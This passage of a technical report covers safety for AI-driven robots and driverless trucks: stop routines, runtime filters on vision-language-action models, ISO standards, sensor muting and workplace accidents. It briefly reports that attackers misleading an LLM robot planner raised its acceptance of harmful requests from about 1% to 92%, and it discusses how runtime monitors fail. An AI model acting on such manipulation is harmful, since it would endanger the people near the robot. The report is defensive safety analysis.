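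In more than a quarter of the evenly sampled moments, the simulated robot could not have stopped safely. In most of these cases it stayed standing, but its arms hit something as they moved to the final stance, because the stop routine did not account for the conveyor. A monitor that stopped the robot before every such moment would prevent it from picking anything up. A routine that held the arms still, or withdrew them along a clear path, would probably prevent many of the failures. Sun and colleagues also propose using the failures they found to improve the stop routine. They have not yet connected the monitor to the robot's stop function.

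Ding and colleagues rightly regard such monitors as a way to reduce the remaining risk but not as a basis for certification, since a learned probability is not a failure rate. A monitor could make the robot kneel or slow down earlier, with the separation distance still based on the longest stop.

### From remote stop to Digit 5

One of the safety designs for Agility Robotics' Digit shows the fail-passive gap in practice. According to Agility Robotics, the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication with it failed. Stopping when the signal disappears is a sound precaution on a truck, but it created a new hazard on Digit.

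The company next put a safety controller on the robot itself, which can intervene if the main control software crashes or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot now performs this stop when it loses communication, and staff at the site can trigger a stop from a handheld control. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers.

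Barriers limit how many robots a site can use. Daniel Diez, chief business officer of Agility Robotics, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 feet. The company presented Digit 5 as its answer on 15 September 2026, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). It uses "cooperative safety" to mean that the robot shares a space with people and keeps a safe distance from them without barriers.

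Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI software to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling is sensible because a low robot has less far to fall and may not need power to stay stable, but the robot must detect the person early enough to kneel before they arrive. If detecting the person and kneeling took two seconds in total, someone walking towards the robot would cover 3.2 metres in that time, and many blind corners give less warning than that.

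Sensors placed away from the robot could detect someone behind a rack before the robot can. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company, on systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide, and on a handheld device for stopping it. But external sensors make the robot's safety depend partly on a network again, so it must still be able to stop or kneel by itself when the connection fails.

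Agility's public claims go further than its published evidence. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a speaker for Agility calls cooperative safety a hard problem and says "we have solved it". Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a vendor's blog post, says Agility reports passing a field safety inspection at a working site. Passing an inspection at one site does not establish that a new model can work safely without barriers. Neither Claims Journal nor Koetsier mentions an independent certificate for Digit 5, and Agility Robotics describes further certification as a goal. A testing body could already certify parts of the design, such as the safety controller, under existing standards, but that would not show how reliably the robot detects people and balances.

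Operating experience doesn't fill this gap yet either. Agility has recorded more than 65,000 hours with its robots, according to Claims Journal, which doesn't report how many times they fell. Even with no dangerous failures, that many hours would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 4.6 per 100,000 hours, which is within the range for level a. Showing level d would require about 46 times as many hours. The hours also come from earlier models behind barriers, so they are weak evidence of how Digit 5 will behave when people walk past it.

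Digit 5 was still in development on 11 November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Koetsier expects the first deliveries in 2027.

### A standard for robots that balance

Existing standards do not fully cover robots like Digit. According to BSI, the driverless truck standard excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, with contributions from Agility.

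The draft will apply to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged and four-legged robots as well as balancing robots on wheels. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a supermarket aisle. It also leaves out robots that an operator steers continuously, robots that people ride or wear, and hazards specific to freezers, such as those in cold stores. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover how to integrate it into a workplace, presumably including much of what Ding and colleagues had to work out for their cell.

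The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute. It became a committee draft in May 2026, and ISO was consulting the committee on it in June. At least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote must then approve it as a draft international standard, and it usually also has to pass as a final draft before publication (ISO, 2026). It still had no publication date in September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

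The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, probably well before the standard is ready. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026, which the EU could later formally recognise. Until that happens, manufacturers have no recognised standard for the hazards of balancing and must use their own risk assessment to show how they meet the law. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to define where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be near it before they talk to a supplier, since different standards may apply to the same humanoid in different jobs.

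China has moved faster on some points. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to 北京日报's interview with one of the drafters, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). A slower robot can stop more easily in mid-stride and collides less forcefully, but the separation distance shrinks only moderately. With the Siemens cell's 1.27-second response, a robot and a person walking towards each other need up to 3.3 metres if the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and up to 2.7 metres at 0.5. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the industry ministry also proposed compulsory standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids on 2 December 2026. The ministry is taking comments until 9 December on whether to start these projects, so it has not yet set any limits on falls or stopping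 times.

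## Limits placed between the AI controller and the motors

A protective stop overrides the task controller. Designers can also place software between the task controller and the motors to pass most commands unchanged and alter or replace dangerous ones. This approach suits vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", into a stream of motor commands. Nobody can inspect such a network to predict where it will move an arm next, so designers use simpler software to check each command before it runs.

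### A trusted fallback

Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers safely on critical machines. An untrusted controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, normally runs the machine. A simpler, trusted controller can bring the machine to a safe condition, and a monitor selects which of the two is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not have to be able to do the untrusted controller's job. A truck's protective stop works on the same principle, with the scanner and safety controller as the monitor and the brake as the fallback.

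The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. The truck from the earlier calculations needs 0.96 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, so switching when an obstacle is 0.9 metres away is too late. Engineers work out a region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback is certain to recover. A truck's state is little more than a speed and a distance, but the set for a walking robot is so hard to calculate that Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a similar one. If engineers can only prove that part of the region is safe, the monitor has to switch earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to avoid some of this early switching by choosing among several fallback controllers while the robot is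 running.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement on a small rover in a corridor about two metres wide. A neural network steered the rover using three distances from a laser scanner, one straight ahead and one diagonally to each side. The trusted software used the same distances to limit the rover to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1.0 in a nearer one. In the nearest zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. When the team doubled the network's speed commands to simulate tampering, the software reduced them near the walls, and the rover completed the course.

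The team kept the side zones short because longer ones would have caused many needless stops in such a narrow corridor. This was a weakness, because the short zones relied on the network never commanding more than 1 metre per second. That limit depended on the untrusted controller, and the simulated tampering removed it. The rover still got through the test, but a designer can't base a safety argument on the behaviour of the part that the safeguard is meant to control. Both controllers also ran on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. This saves space and power, but a fault in the chip could disable both controllers.

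### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A control barrier function intervenes more gradually than a switch. Suppose a robot drives in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them and C is the required separation, the barrier function is

h = d − C

The separation is sufficient as long as h is not negative. The barrier condition allows h to shrink only in proportion to its size:

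rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The designer chooses the constant γ. A large value lets the robot approach fast and brake late, while a small one slows it earlier. If the robot approaches at speed v, h changes at the rate −v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ γ × (d − C)

With a required separation of 0.5 metres and γ at 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At half a metre it must stop. If the AI controller commands 1.0 metre per second throughout, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 2 metres and halves it at 1 metre. A robot that always drives at the limit covers 63 per cent of the remaining distance to the half-metre line every second, so it keeps approaching the line without crossing it.

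An arm moves in several directions at once and may have to avoid several objects, each with its own condition. The filter searches for the command that satisfies all the conditions and differs least from the AI controller's. If the original command already satisfies them, the filter passes it on unchanged.

### What the guarantee assumes

The formula above assumes the person is standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the filter must subtract that speed from the limit. At 2 metres the result is −0.1 metres per second, so the robot would have to back away. Parma and colleagues account for both movements by calculating h from the predicted closest approach.

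The guarantee also depends on measuring the distance accurately. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 30 centimetres, the robot stops 20 centimetres from the person instead of 50. If the sensor does not detect the person, the filter applies no limit.

The brakes must be strong enough too. A robot that follows the speed limit exactly must decelerate at γ × v. Suppose a truck can brake at only 1.0 metre per second squared and the designer sets γ to 2 per second. The truck may then drive at 1.5 metres per second until it is 1.25 metres from the person. Even with no delay, it needs 1.13 metres to stop, which leaves it 12 centimetres from the person. With γ at 1, it would start braking at 2 metres and stop outside the half-metre line. Designers can avoid this error by including the braking distance in h.

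Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for example when an object suddenly appears beside the arm. Parma and colleagues' controller then brakes as hard as the motors allow. The filter in Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, instead executes the AI controller's original command and logs the event. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but it removes protection when a collision is most likely.

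### How much filters help

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter that adds a barrier function to an existing vision-language-action model. A second model uses the instruction and camera image to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates this object, and software fits an ellipsoid around the points that depth cameras measure on it. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h is the gap between the two. Calculating the corrected command takes about a third of a millisecond.

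Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs on SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path. The share of collision-free runs rose from 17 to 69 per cent. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the arm knocked obstacles onto the things it had to pick up less often.

Agarwal extended the method to the wrist and forearm and tracked moving obstacles. A filter that only pushes the arm away from an obstacle can leave it in a position unlike any in the model's training data, and the model may then be unable to resume the task. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* with software that plans a route around the obstacle and back to the original path. All three studies used the same AI model, π0.5. The table gives the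 share of simulated runs without a collision.

| Test | No filter | AEGIS | Extended filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, fixed obstacles | 17.1% | 68.9% | not applicable |
| Agarwal, fixed obstacles | 16.6% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Agarwal, moving obstacles | 34.4% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Park and colleagues, fixed obstacles | not tested | 64.7% | 69.1% |

Both studies that measured the benefit of adding a filter found it to be large, and their results were similar. Park and colleagues' improvement on AEGIS is much less certain, because their percentages imply 320 runs per method. The gain therefore amounts to 14 runs, which could easily be chance. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports a higher figure on the same benchmark, 82.8 per cent, for a method that applies the barrier condition while the model is still generating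 its commands. This makes the limit part of the AI controller's own software and so harder to assess separately.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle. AEGIS also discards the outermost 20 per cent of the measured points as probable errors, so the ellipsoid may not enclose the whole obstacle. Collisions can also have causes other than perception. In one of Agarwal's tests, obstacles moved 30 centimetres during the run, and the arm disturbed them in 46 per cent of runs without a filter, 22 per cent with one, and still 18 per cent when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and movement. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the filter only approximated how the other parts of the arm would move.

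These tests count a collision whenever an obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre, which includes harmless touches. Under a narrower count, Agarwal's filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot itself touched a moving obstacle from 54 to 13 per cent. On a real arm, contacts fell from 11 runs in 16 to 3 in 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. With so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could be between about 4 and 46 per cent. The obstacles in these studies were objects such as bottles and boxes, so the results provide little evidence about protecting a person who reaches into the workspace.

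### Advice, filters and safety-rated functions

Limits on an AI-driven robot come in three grades. The first is advice, which is a rule in the controller's prompt or a behavior learned in training. The second is a software filter, which checks or changes the controller's commands, usually on the same computer. The third is a safety-rated function, which runs on separate hardware with a known failure rate. Normally only the third counts in a safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use.

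The robot constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) are an example of advice. They are lists of written rules for a model to follow. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested how well models apply such rules. A prompt might state that a robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, then ask the model to point to the objects in a picture that it may lift. Across 164 pictures, the models chose at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Special training and more time to reason reduced the errors. No robot moved in this test, and newer models have since replaced those of September 2025.

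Training on safe examples has limits as well. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations. When the arm had to work around a human hand holding an object, π0.5, the best model overall, completed 51 to 59 per cent of runs without breaking a safety rule. With unfamiliar objects in the hand, it collided in 10 per cent of runs. A version trained on a tenth of the demonstrations collided in 12.7 per cent, so ten times as much data helped only a little. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything had no collisions and completed 87 per cent of the runs. Most of the models' failures were unfinished tasks, not collisions, but a site can't assume that a failing robot will stop before it hits someone.

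Filters are stronger than advice because they act on every command, but they still fail far more often than safety functions are allowed to. In Hu and colleagues' test, 31 per cent of runs had a collision. Each run took about 13 seconds, so this corresponds to almost 90 runs with a collision per hour. Even performance level a, the lowest, allows less than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. The collision rate in the test was nearly a million times that limit, although the scenes were designed to provoke collisions and few of these would have injured anyone.

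Google DeepMind's robot models are designed to stop work when they detect a person entering their operating area. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the company's approach, which combines the model's reasoning about safety with lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. This combination makes sense on an industrial site if the lowest level is a safety-rated function. The model's reasoning can reduce the number of dangerous actions it proposes, and a filter on its commands can keep the robot working when it would otherwise have to stop.

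In *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026), Amir Sharif, founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, argues that software should take over more of the protection because fixed fences hold back robots that keep learning new tasks. He proposes a "virtual, programmable cage" whose boundaries change as robots and people move. He also prefers several cheap sensors of different kinds to expensive safety-rated ones, with engineers validating the whole system. His company may profit from such a change, but the idea is reasonable in principle, since safety controllers already run software and the speed limit derived above takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one comparison. The harder part is measuring distance with a known failure rate, which a certified controller would need. Several cheap sensors provide this only if they rarely fail together, and three cameras facing the same low sun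 could all miss the same person.

*ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, rightly argues that an AI model's benchmark score cannot establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The score does not cover the robot's brakes, its load or the width of the aisle.

### Hazards that distance sensors miss

A robot can stay within its distance and speed limits and still deliver the wrong chemical, park in front of an emergency exit or carry a blade at chest height. The system could require more separation to allow for the blade's length, provided it registers that the robot is holding one. But a robot arm that is allowed to touch people at low speed would no longer be safe if it held a blade. A protective stop could make a blocked exit worse by leaving the robot in the doorway. If the robot delivers the wrong chemical, the danger may begin only after the robot has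 left.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for autonomous vehicles focus on collisions and similar local dangers, not on whether a high-level command suits the vehicle's mission. Robot arms have the same problem. Cui and colleagues often observed stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike, and a barrier function would have allowed these movements.

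Software meant to catch such errors has to interpret the task. Cui and colleagues gave two AI models written instructions with a picture of the scene and asked whether the action was safe. One model rejected 80 per cent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 per cent of those with a subtle hazard. The other rejected 56 and 36 per cent, respectively.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a filter that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The designer writes general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas. A language model that never receives the user's instructions uses the robot's map of rooms and objects to turn these rules into formal conditions, such as never entering a certain area. A conventional program then checks the plan against these conditions and blocks it if it violates any.

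In simulation, the unprotected robot planner accepted only 1.3 per cent of harmful requests when people made them directly. When attackers tried to mislead it, the share rose to 92.3 per cent, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 per cent. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks in the test. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program always enforces the conditions, but the language model may write the wrong ones. For example, it sometimes failed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it cannot protect an exit that the map does not show.

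These filters can also block safe commands. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compared several ways of approving commands for simulated robots. Checks based on fixed constraints authorised 26 to 39 per cent of the unsafe commands. Checks by language models authorised none, but blocked so many safe commands that the paper describes them as impractical. The paper's own system, SafeGate, also authorised no unsafe commands.

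Site designers can turn some hazards that depend on meaning, such as delivering the wrong chemical, into conditions that a simple device can check. If a robot delivers chemicals to a mixing station, a barcode reader can keep the station's valve locked until the code on the container matches the order. This interlock works without interpreting the task, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail. However, the container must be labeled correctly. Someone must also think of the hazard in advance, so language-based filters are most useful for the hazards that nobody listed.

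## Zones, gates and the muting of sensors

Besides guarding single hazards, for example with a locked valve, site designers set rules for whole areas of floor, called zones. Each zone has its own rules on who may enter, how fast robots may move and which sensors must be active. Fences and gates enclose the strictest zones. In a few places the rules let a truck switch off the sensors that detect people, because it could not do its job with them on.

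### Five kinds of zone

The older European truck standard, EN 1525, distinguished only two kinds of zone, while the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 defines five. According to Pilz, this edition allows higher speeds in restricted zones, and according to the vendor Fabrico, it allows lighter protection in confined zones.

| Zone | Who may be there | What trucks may do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | Workers who know about the trucks | Drive at rated speed with enough clearance and active personnel detection |
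| Operating hazard zone (part of an operating zone) | The same workers, with extra warnings | Drive at reduced speed, for example close to a wall or while transferring a load |
| Restricted zone (enclosed) | Authorised people only | Drive faster, after a detailed hazard analysis and with additional safeguards |
| Confined zone (enclosed) | Nobody while trucks are running | Run with reduced protective measures |
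| Public zone | Anyone, trained or not | The standard sets no requirements |

An authorised person is someone the site operator has designated and trained on the specific hazards. In a restricted zone, the designer must expect such people to be near moving trucks. In a confined zone, the enclosure provides most of the protection, so its openings need as much care as the trucks' own sensors. A person can walk behind a forklift through any opening wide enough for the truck. TÜV Rheinland's diagram of the standard's protective measures includes truck access to and from confined zones.

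Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* points out that two machines can still collide in a confined zone that excludes people, for instance when a truck docks with a conveyor. The same article notes a drawback of the ordinary operating zone, where trucks keep to the speed limits for human presence even when nobody is there.

### Clearance, detection and speed

Designers classify an aisle mainly by the space around the truck. An adult needs a gap of about half a metre to stand beside a passing truck without being crushed. The table combines an example from Pilz with an extract from the standard's 2020 edition that appears in TÜV Rheinland's guide.

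| Clearance | Personnel detection | Maximum speed | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Active | Rated speed | Operating |
| More than 500 mm on both sides and ahead | Muted | 0.3 m/s | Operating hazard |
| 100 to 500 mm on one side | Active | 1.2 m/s | Operating hazard |

A truck 1 metre wide therefore needs an aisle slightly more than 2 metres wide to drive at its rated speed. If the load is wider than the truck, the designer measures the clearance from the load. In a 50-metre aisle, a limit of 1.2 metres per second instead of 1.6 adds about ten seconds to each trip, which many sites would accept to fit in another row of racks. The narrower aisle also needs warning signs, and a worker who meets a truck there may have no room to step aside.

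At 0.3 metres per second a truck moves at less than a fifth of walking speed, so most people can get out of its way. But contact can still be harmful. In the spring model from the section on separation distance, a 3-tonne truck that traps someone against a rack at this speed produces a peak force of about 2,600 newtons, and its motor may go on pushing. The 2020 edition permits a truck with muted detection to restart by itself after a stop if more than 500 millimetres is clear on at least one side or ahead, and if a risk assessment finds it acceptable.

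The truck's own equipment has to enforce these speed limits. Pilz lists level d as the minimum for braking control and level c for detecting excessive speed. The minimum for load handling is level b, but Pilz warns that a risk assessment may often require a higher level. This warning matters most at transfer points, where the truck moves its forks while its detection of people is reduced.

A zone class is also valid only while the aisle stays as the designer measured it. If someone leaves a pallet against the rack, the gap may shrink from 600 to 200 millimetres, but the truck's stored speed limit won't change. Floor markings help staff keep the space clear, and regular inspections show whether they do.

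### Entering a robot-only area

People have to enter a confined zone when robots inside it drop cartons or break down. On a fenced floor with many small robots, entry typically takes seven steps.

1. A worker presses a request button at the gate. The fleet manager sends the robots out of that section or lets them finish their current movement, so that none stops with a load halfway onto a conveyor.
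2. The safety controller disables the drives of any robots still in the section, checks that they are standing still and keeps others from driving in. It uses its own signals for this, because the fleet manager's record of an empty section could be wrong.
3. The gate's lock releases. The worker takes a key from a panel beside the gate and goes in.
4. The open gate and the missing key each keep the drives disabled while the worker is inside.
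5. The worker leaves and closes the gate. Nothing moves.
6. Someone checks that the section is empty. If racks block the view from the gate, the designer can put a button at the far end that a worker must press on a last walk through the section.
7. The worker returns the key and presses the reset button, which nobody inside can reach. A separate start command puts the robots back to work.

Stopping robots that are far from the worker wastes operating time. If 200 robots stand still for five minutes, the site loses almost 17 robot-hours. Dividing the floor into ten equal sections and stopping only the worker's section cuts the loss to a tenth, provided the safety layer reliably keeps robots in the other sections from entering it.

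A simple interlock switch on the gate stops the robots only once the gate opens. The truck in the earlier examples takes 1.8 seconds to stop, and a person can walk 2.88 metres in that time, so the gate would have to be about 3 metres from the nearest route. Guard locking avoids the need for this distance by holding the gate shut until the robots have stopped. Most of these locks use a spring to close and need electricity to open, so a power failure does not let someone in while a heavy machine is still coasting. A power failure could also trap someone inside, so the lock needs a release handle on the inside that works without power.

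An interlocked gate protects only people who enter through it. The die-casting operator mentioned in the section on accidents died in 1984 after crossing a safety rail. According to NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, the entrance had an interlock, but the rail covered only two sides of the robot's working area and no other sensor could detect a person inside.

### A closed door with someone inside

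On 5 February 2019, an American worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. A robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which relies on an OSHA document. The summary does not explain why the worker closed the door or what made the arm move.

Whatever the reason, the accident shows that a door interlock cannot detect whether someone is inside the machine. The switch detects only the door's position, so the safety controller receives the same signal from a closed door either way. Closing the door should therefore never be enough to start a machine that a person can fit inside. A worker can also put a padlock through the bolt so that nobody can close the door.

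Requiring a reset is not enough by itself. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an 18-year-old maintenance worker entered a robot enclosure on 2 December 2024 to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as intended. A coworker who did not know that the worker was still inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. Nobody had made sure that the enclosure was empty before the reset.

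Personal keys address this mistake. Each person who enters takes a key from the panel and keeps it, and the safety controller blocks the reset until every key is back. If the coworker had pressed the button under this system, nothing would have happened. Like the vests in Amazon's warehouses, the keys do not protect anyone who goes in without one, such as a person who follows a colleague through the gate. Scanners inside the enclosure can supplement the keys if they cover the places where people work.

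### Lockout for maintenance

Keys and interlocks suit short visits, such as picking up a carton. Someone who reaches into a machine to repair it needs a lockout. The technician switches off the energy supply, padlocks the switch in the off position and keeps the only key. The technician then releases stored energy, for example by lowering raised forks, and tries to start the machine to confirm that it has no power. If several people work on the machine, each adds a padlock, so nobody can switch the supply on until everyone has finished.

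A robot that has stopped to wait for a sensor may still have full power, and clearing the fault may restart it. In June 2016, 20-year-old Regina Allen Elsea entered a robot station at an Alabama plant to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line had stopped. The robot restarted and crushed her. According to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016), OSHA found that her employer, Ajin, had no procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance. Ajin and two staffing agencies faced penalties of more than $2.5 million in total.

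Driverless trucks complicate lockout because each carries its own battery. They can all still move after the building's power is switched off, and isolating the truck under repair does not stop the others. In the 2021 accident described earlier, a second vehicle struck a worker who was attending to the first. A technician working in an aisle therefore has to lock out the broken truck and close that part of the aisle to traffic.

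Some faults appear only while the machine has power. To diagnose them, technicians use a mode in which the machine moves slowly and only while they hold a control. On many robot arms, the control is a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

Clearing a jam may take 20 seconds, but isolating and restarting the machine may take several minutes, so there is constant pressure to skip these procedures. After a man died at a lathe in Wisconsin in 2016, an OSHA official said that employers too often bypass machine safety features to speed up production, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Designers can reduce the pressure by putting sensors and likely jam points where staff can reach them from outside the fence.

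### Why sensors are muted

A protective device can also stop legitimate work. When a forklift approaches a rack to put down a pallet, the rack enters the forklift's protective field and triggers a stop. A pallet on a conveyor interrupts the light curtain in front of a robot cell just as a person would. Muting automatically and temporarily suspends the protective device under defined conditions so that the load can pass.

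At a conveyor, engineers often add two light beams that cross just beyond the curtain, on the robot's side. A pallet is wide enough to block both beams before it reaches the curtain. If it blocks them at nearly the same time, the safety controller ignores the curtain until the pallet has passed. A person is usually too narrow to block both beams without first walking through the curtain, which stops the robot. Someone might still squeeze in beside a pallet, so the opening should be barely wider than the load.

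Trucks need to mute their sensors at transfer points, gates and narrow rack aisles. A truck has to be in the right place before it mutes them, so its position becomes part of the safety function. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Safe Positioning of Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reports that the standards require level d for determining the position. The company sells sensors for this purpose, and its system checks the truck's navigation data against a radio transponder in the floor.

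Muting has to end as soon as the reason for it does. A pallet 1.2 metres long on a conveyor moving at 0.2 metres per second passes the curtain in six seconds, so the controller might allow ten. If the pallet jams, the curtain becomes active again after ten seconds and the cell stops. For a truck, muting should end when the truck leaves the transfer point, exceeds the speed limit or loses one of the signals that permitted muting, or when the time limit expires. Without the speed condition, a truck that drove off at 1.6 metres per second with five seconds of muting left would travel 8 metres unable to detect anyone.

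Short periods of muting add up. A truck that docks 20 times an hour and mutes its sensors for four seconds each time has them muted for 2.2 per cent of the hour. In a fleet of 200 such trucks, four or five have muted sensors at any moment, on average. Designers can limit the danger by muting only the part of the field that the rack occupies, so that the truck still detects someone beside the rack.

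### NVIDIA's trailer-loading design

NVIDIA proposes muting a forklift's sensors inside a lorry trailer while site cameras watch for people, which could save a lot of time. A forklift that loads 26 pallets one at a time into a 13.6-metre trailer drives about 350 metres inside it. That takes around 20 minutes at 0.3 metres per second and less than four at 1.6.

The software divides the task into four parts. The first is a network of cameras that detects and tracks people and forklifts, and reports an event when someone enters a marked area around the dock or a forklift crosses a virtual line at the trailer's entrance. The second combines events from different cameras and passes on only those with high confidence. The third is the monitor for unfamiliar images and blocked lenses described earlier. The fourth is separate decision logic that mutes the forklift's sensors only when the forklift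 is inside the trailer and no worker is in the loading area. A related page from NVIDIA describes the cameras as a virtual fence that also covers the trailer's interior.

| Failure | The design's response | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks a camera, a light fails or steam obscures the view | The image monitor raises an alarm, and the forklift's sensors become active until conditions recover | The monitor has to notice, even if only a corner of the view is hidden |
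| A message arrives late | The software discards it as out of date | The discarded message may be the one reporting that a person has entered |
| A person enters while the sensors are muted | The entry event makes the forklift's sensors active again | The cameras must detect the person, and the signal needs time to arrive |
| A person is already inside | Muting does not begin while the cameras detect a worker in the loading area | Cargo may hide someone in the trailer |

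Discarding late messages is safe only if the system also responds when valid messages stop arriving. Otherwise, if the last valid message showed an empty area and the next one arrives too late, the logic might keep muting based on old information. The image monitor partly addresses this by checking for lost connections. A stronger rule would let muting continue only while fresh confirmations of an empty area keep arriving, as in the radio stop circuits described earlier. NVIDIA's description does not mention such a rule, but developers can customise the logic to add one.

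If the software inferred that the area was empty only by counting entries and exits, it would miss anyone already there when it was switched on. The cameras therefore have to look for people directly, and after every restart a worker should check the dock and trailer before any sensor is muted, just as at a gate.

The size of the marked area depends on how quickly the system can detect a worker and stop the forklift. Suppose the area's boundary is 5 metres from the trailer's entrance. A worker walks that far in 3.1 seconds, and a forklift with the braking performance used earlier needs up to 1.8 seconds to stop. This leaves 1.3 seconds for the cameras, software and network. With a boundary at 2.5 metres, the worker would reach the entrance in 1.6 seconds, before the forklift could stop even if the signal were instant. NVIDIA has not published a reaction time for the design, so each site would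 have to measure its own.

The design is also hard to fit into the truck standard's zones. In an ordinary aisle, the standard limits a truck with muted detection to 0.3 metres per second, which would cancel most of the benefit. For the forklift to drive faster, the site would probably have to treat the trailer and dock as a confined zone, which requires an enclosure intended to keep people out. Cameras can detect a person who has entered, but they can't keep people out. A physical gate across the dock, locked while the forklift's detection is muted, would solve this, and the cameras could check that nobody was inside before the gate locked. However, loading would have to pause whenever someone needed to enter the dock.

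### Inspecting a concept and certifying a system

An inspection of a safety concept, such as TÜV Rheinland's for this design, examines a plan. It typically covers which hazards the plan considers, how tasks are divided between components and how the system should respond to faults. It cannot establish whether the cameras at a particular dock cover every corner, how long the signals take there or how often the detector misses people in the lighting there.

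The surrounding products were also at an early stage when NVIDIA launched them in 2026. TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the computer, its safety software and the sensor connection for "certification readiness", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. The trailer-loading software was in early access, and NVIDIA distributes it with simulation testing tools under an evaluation licence.

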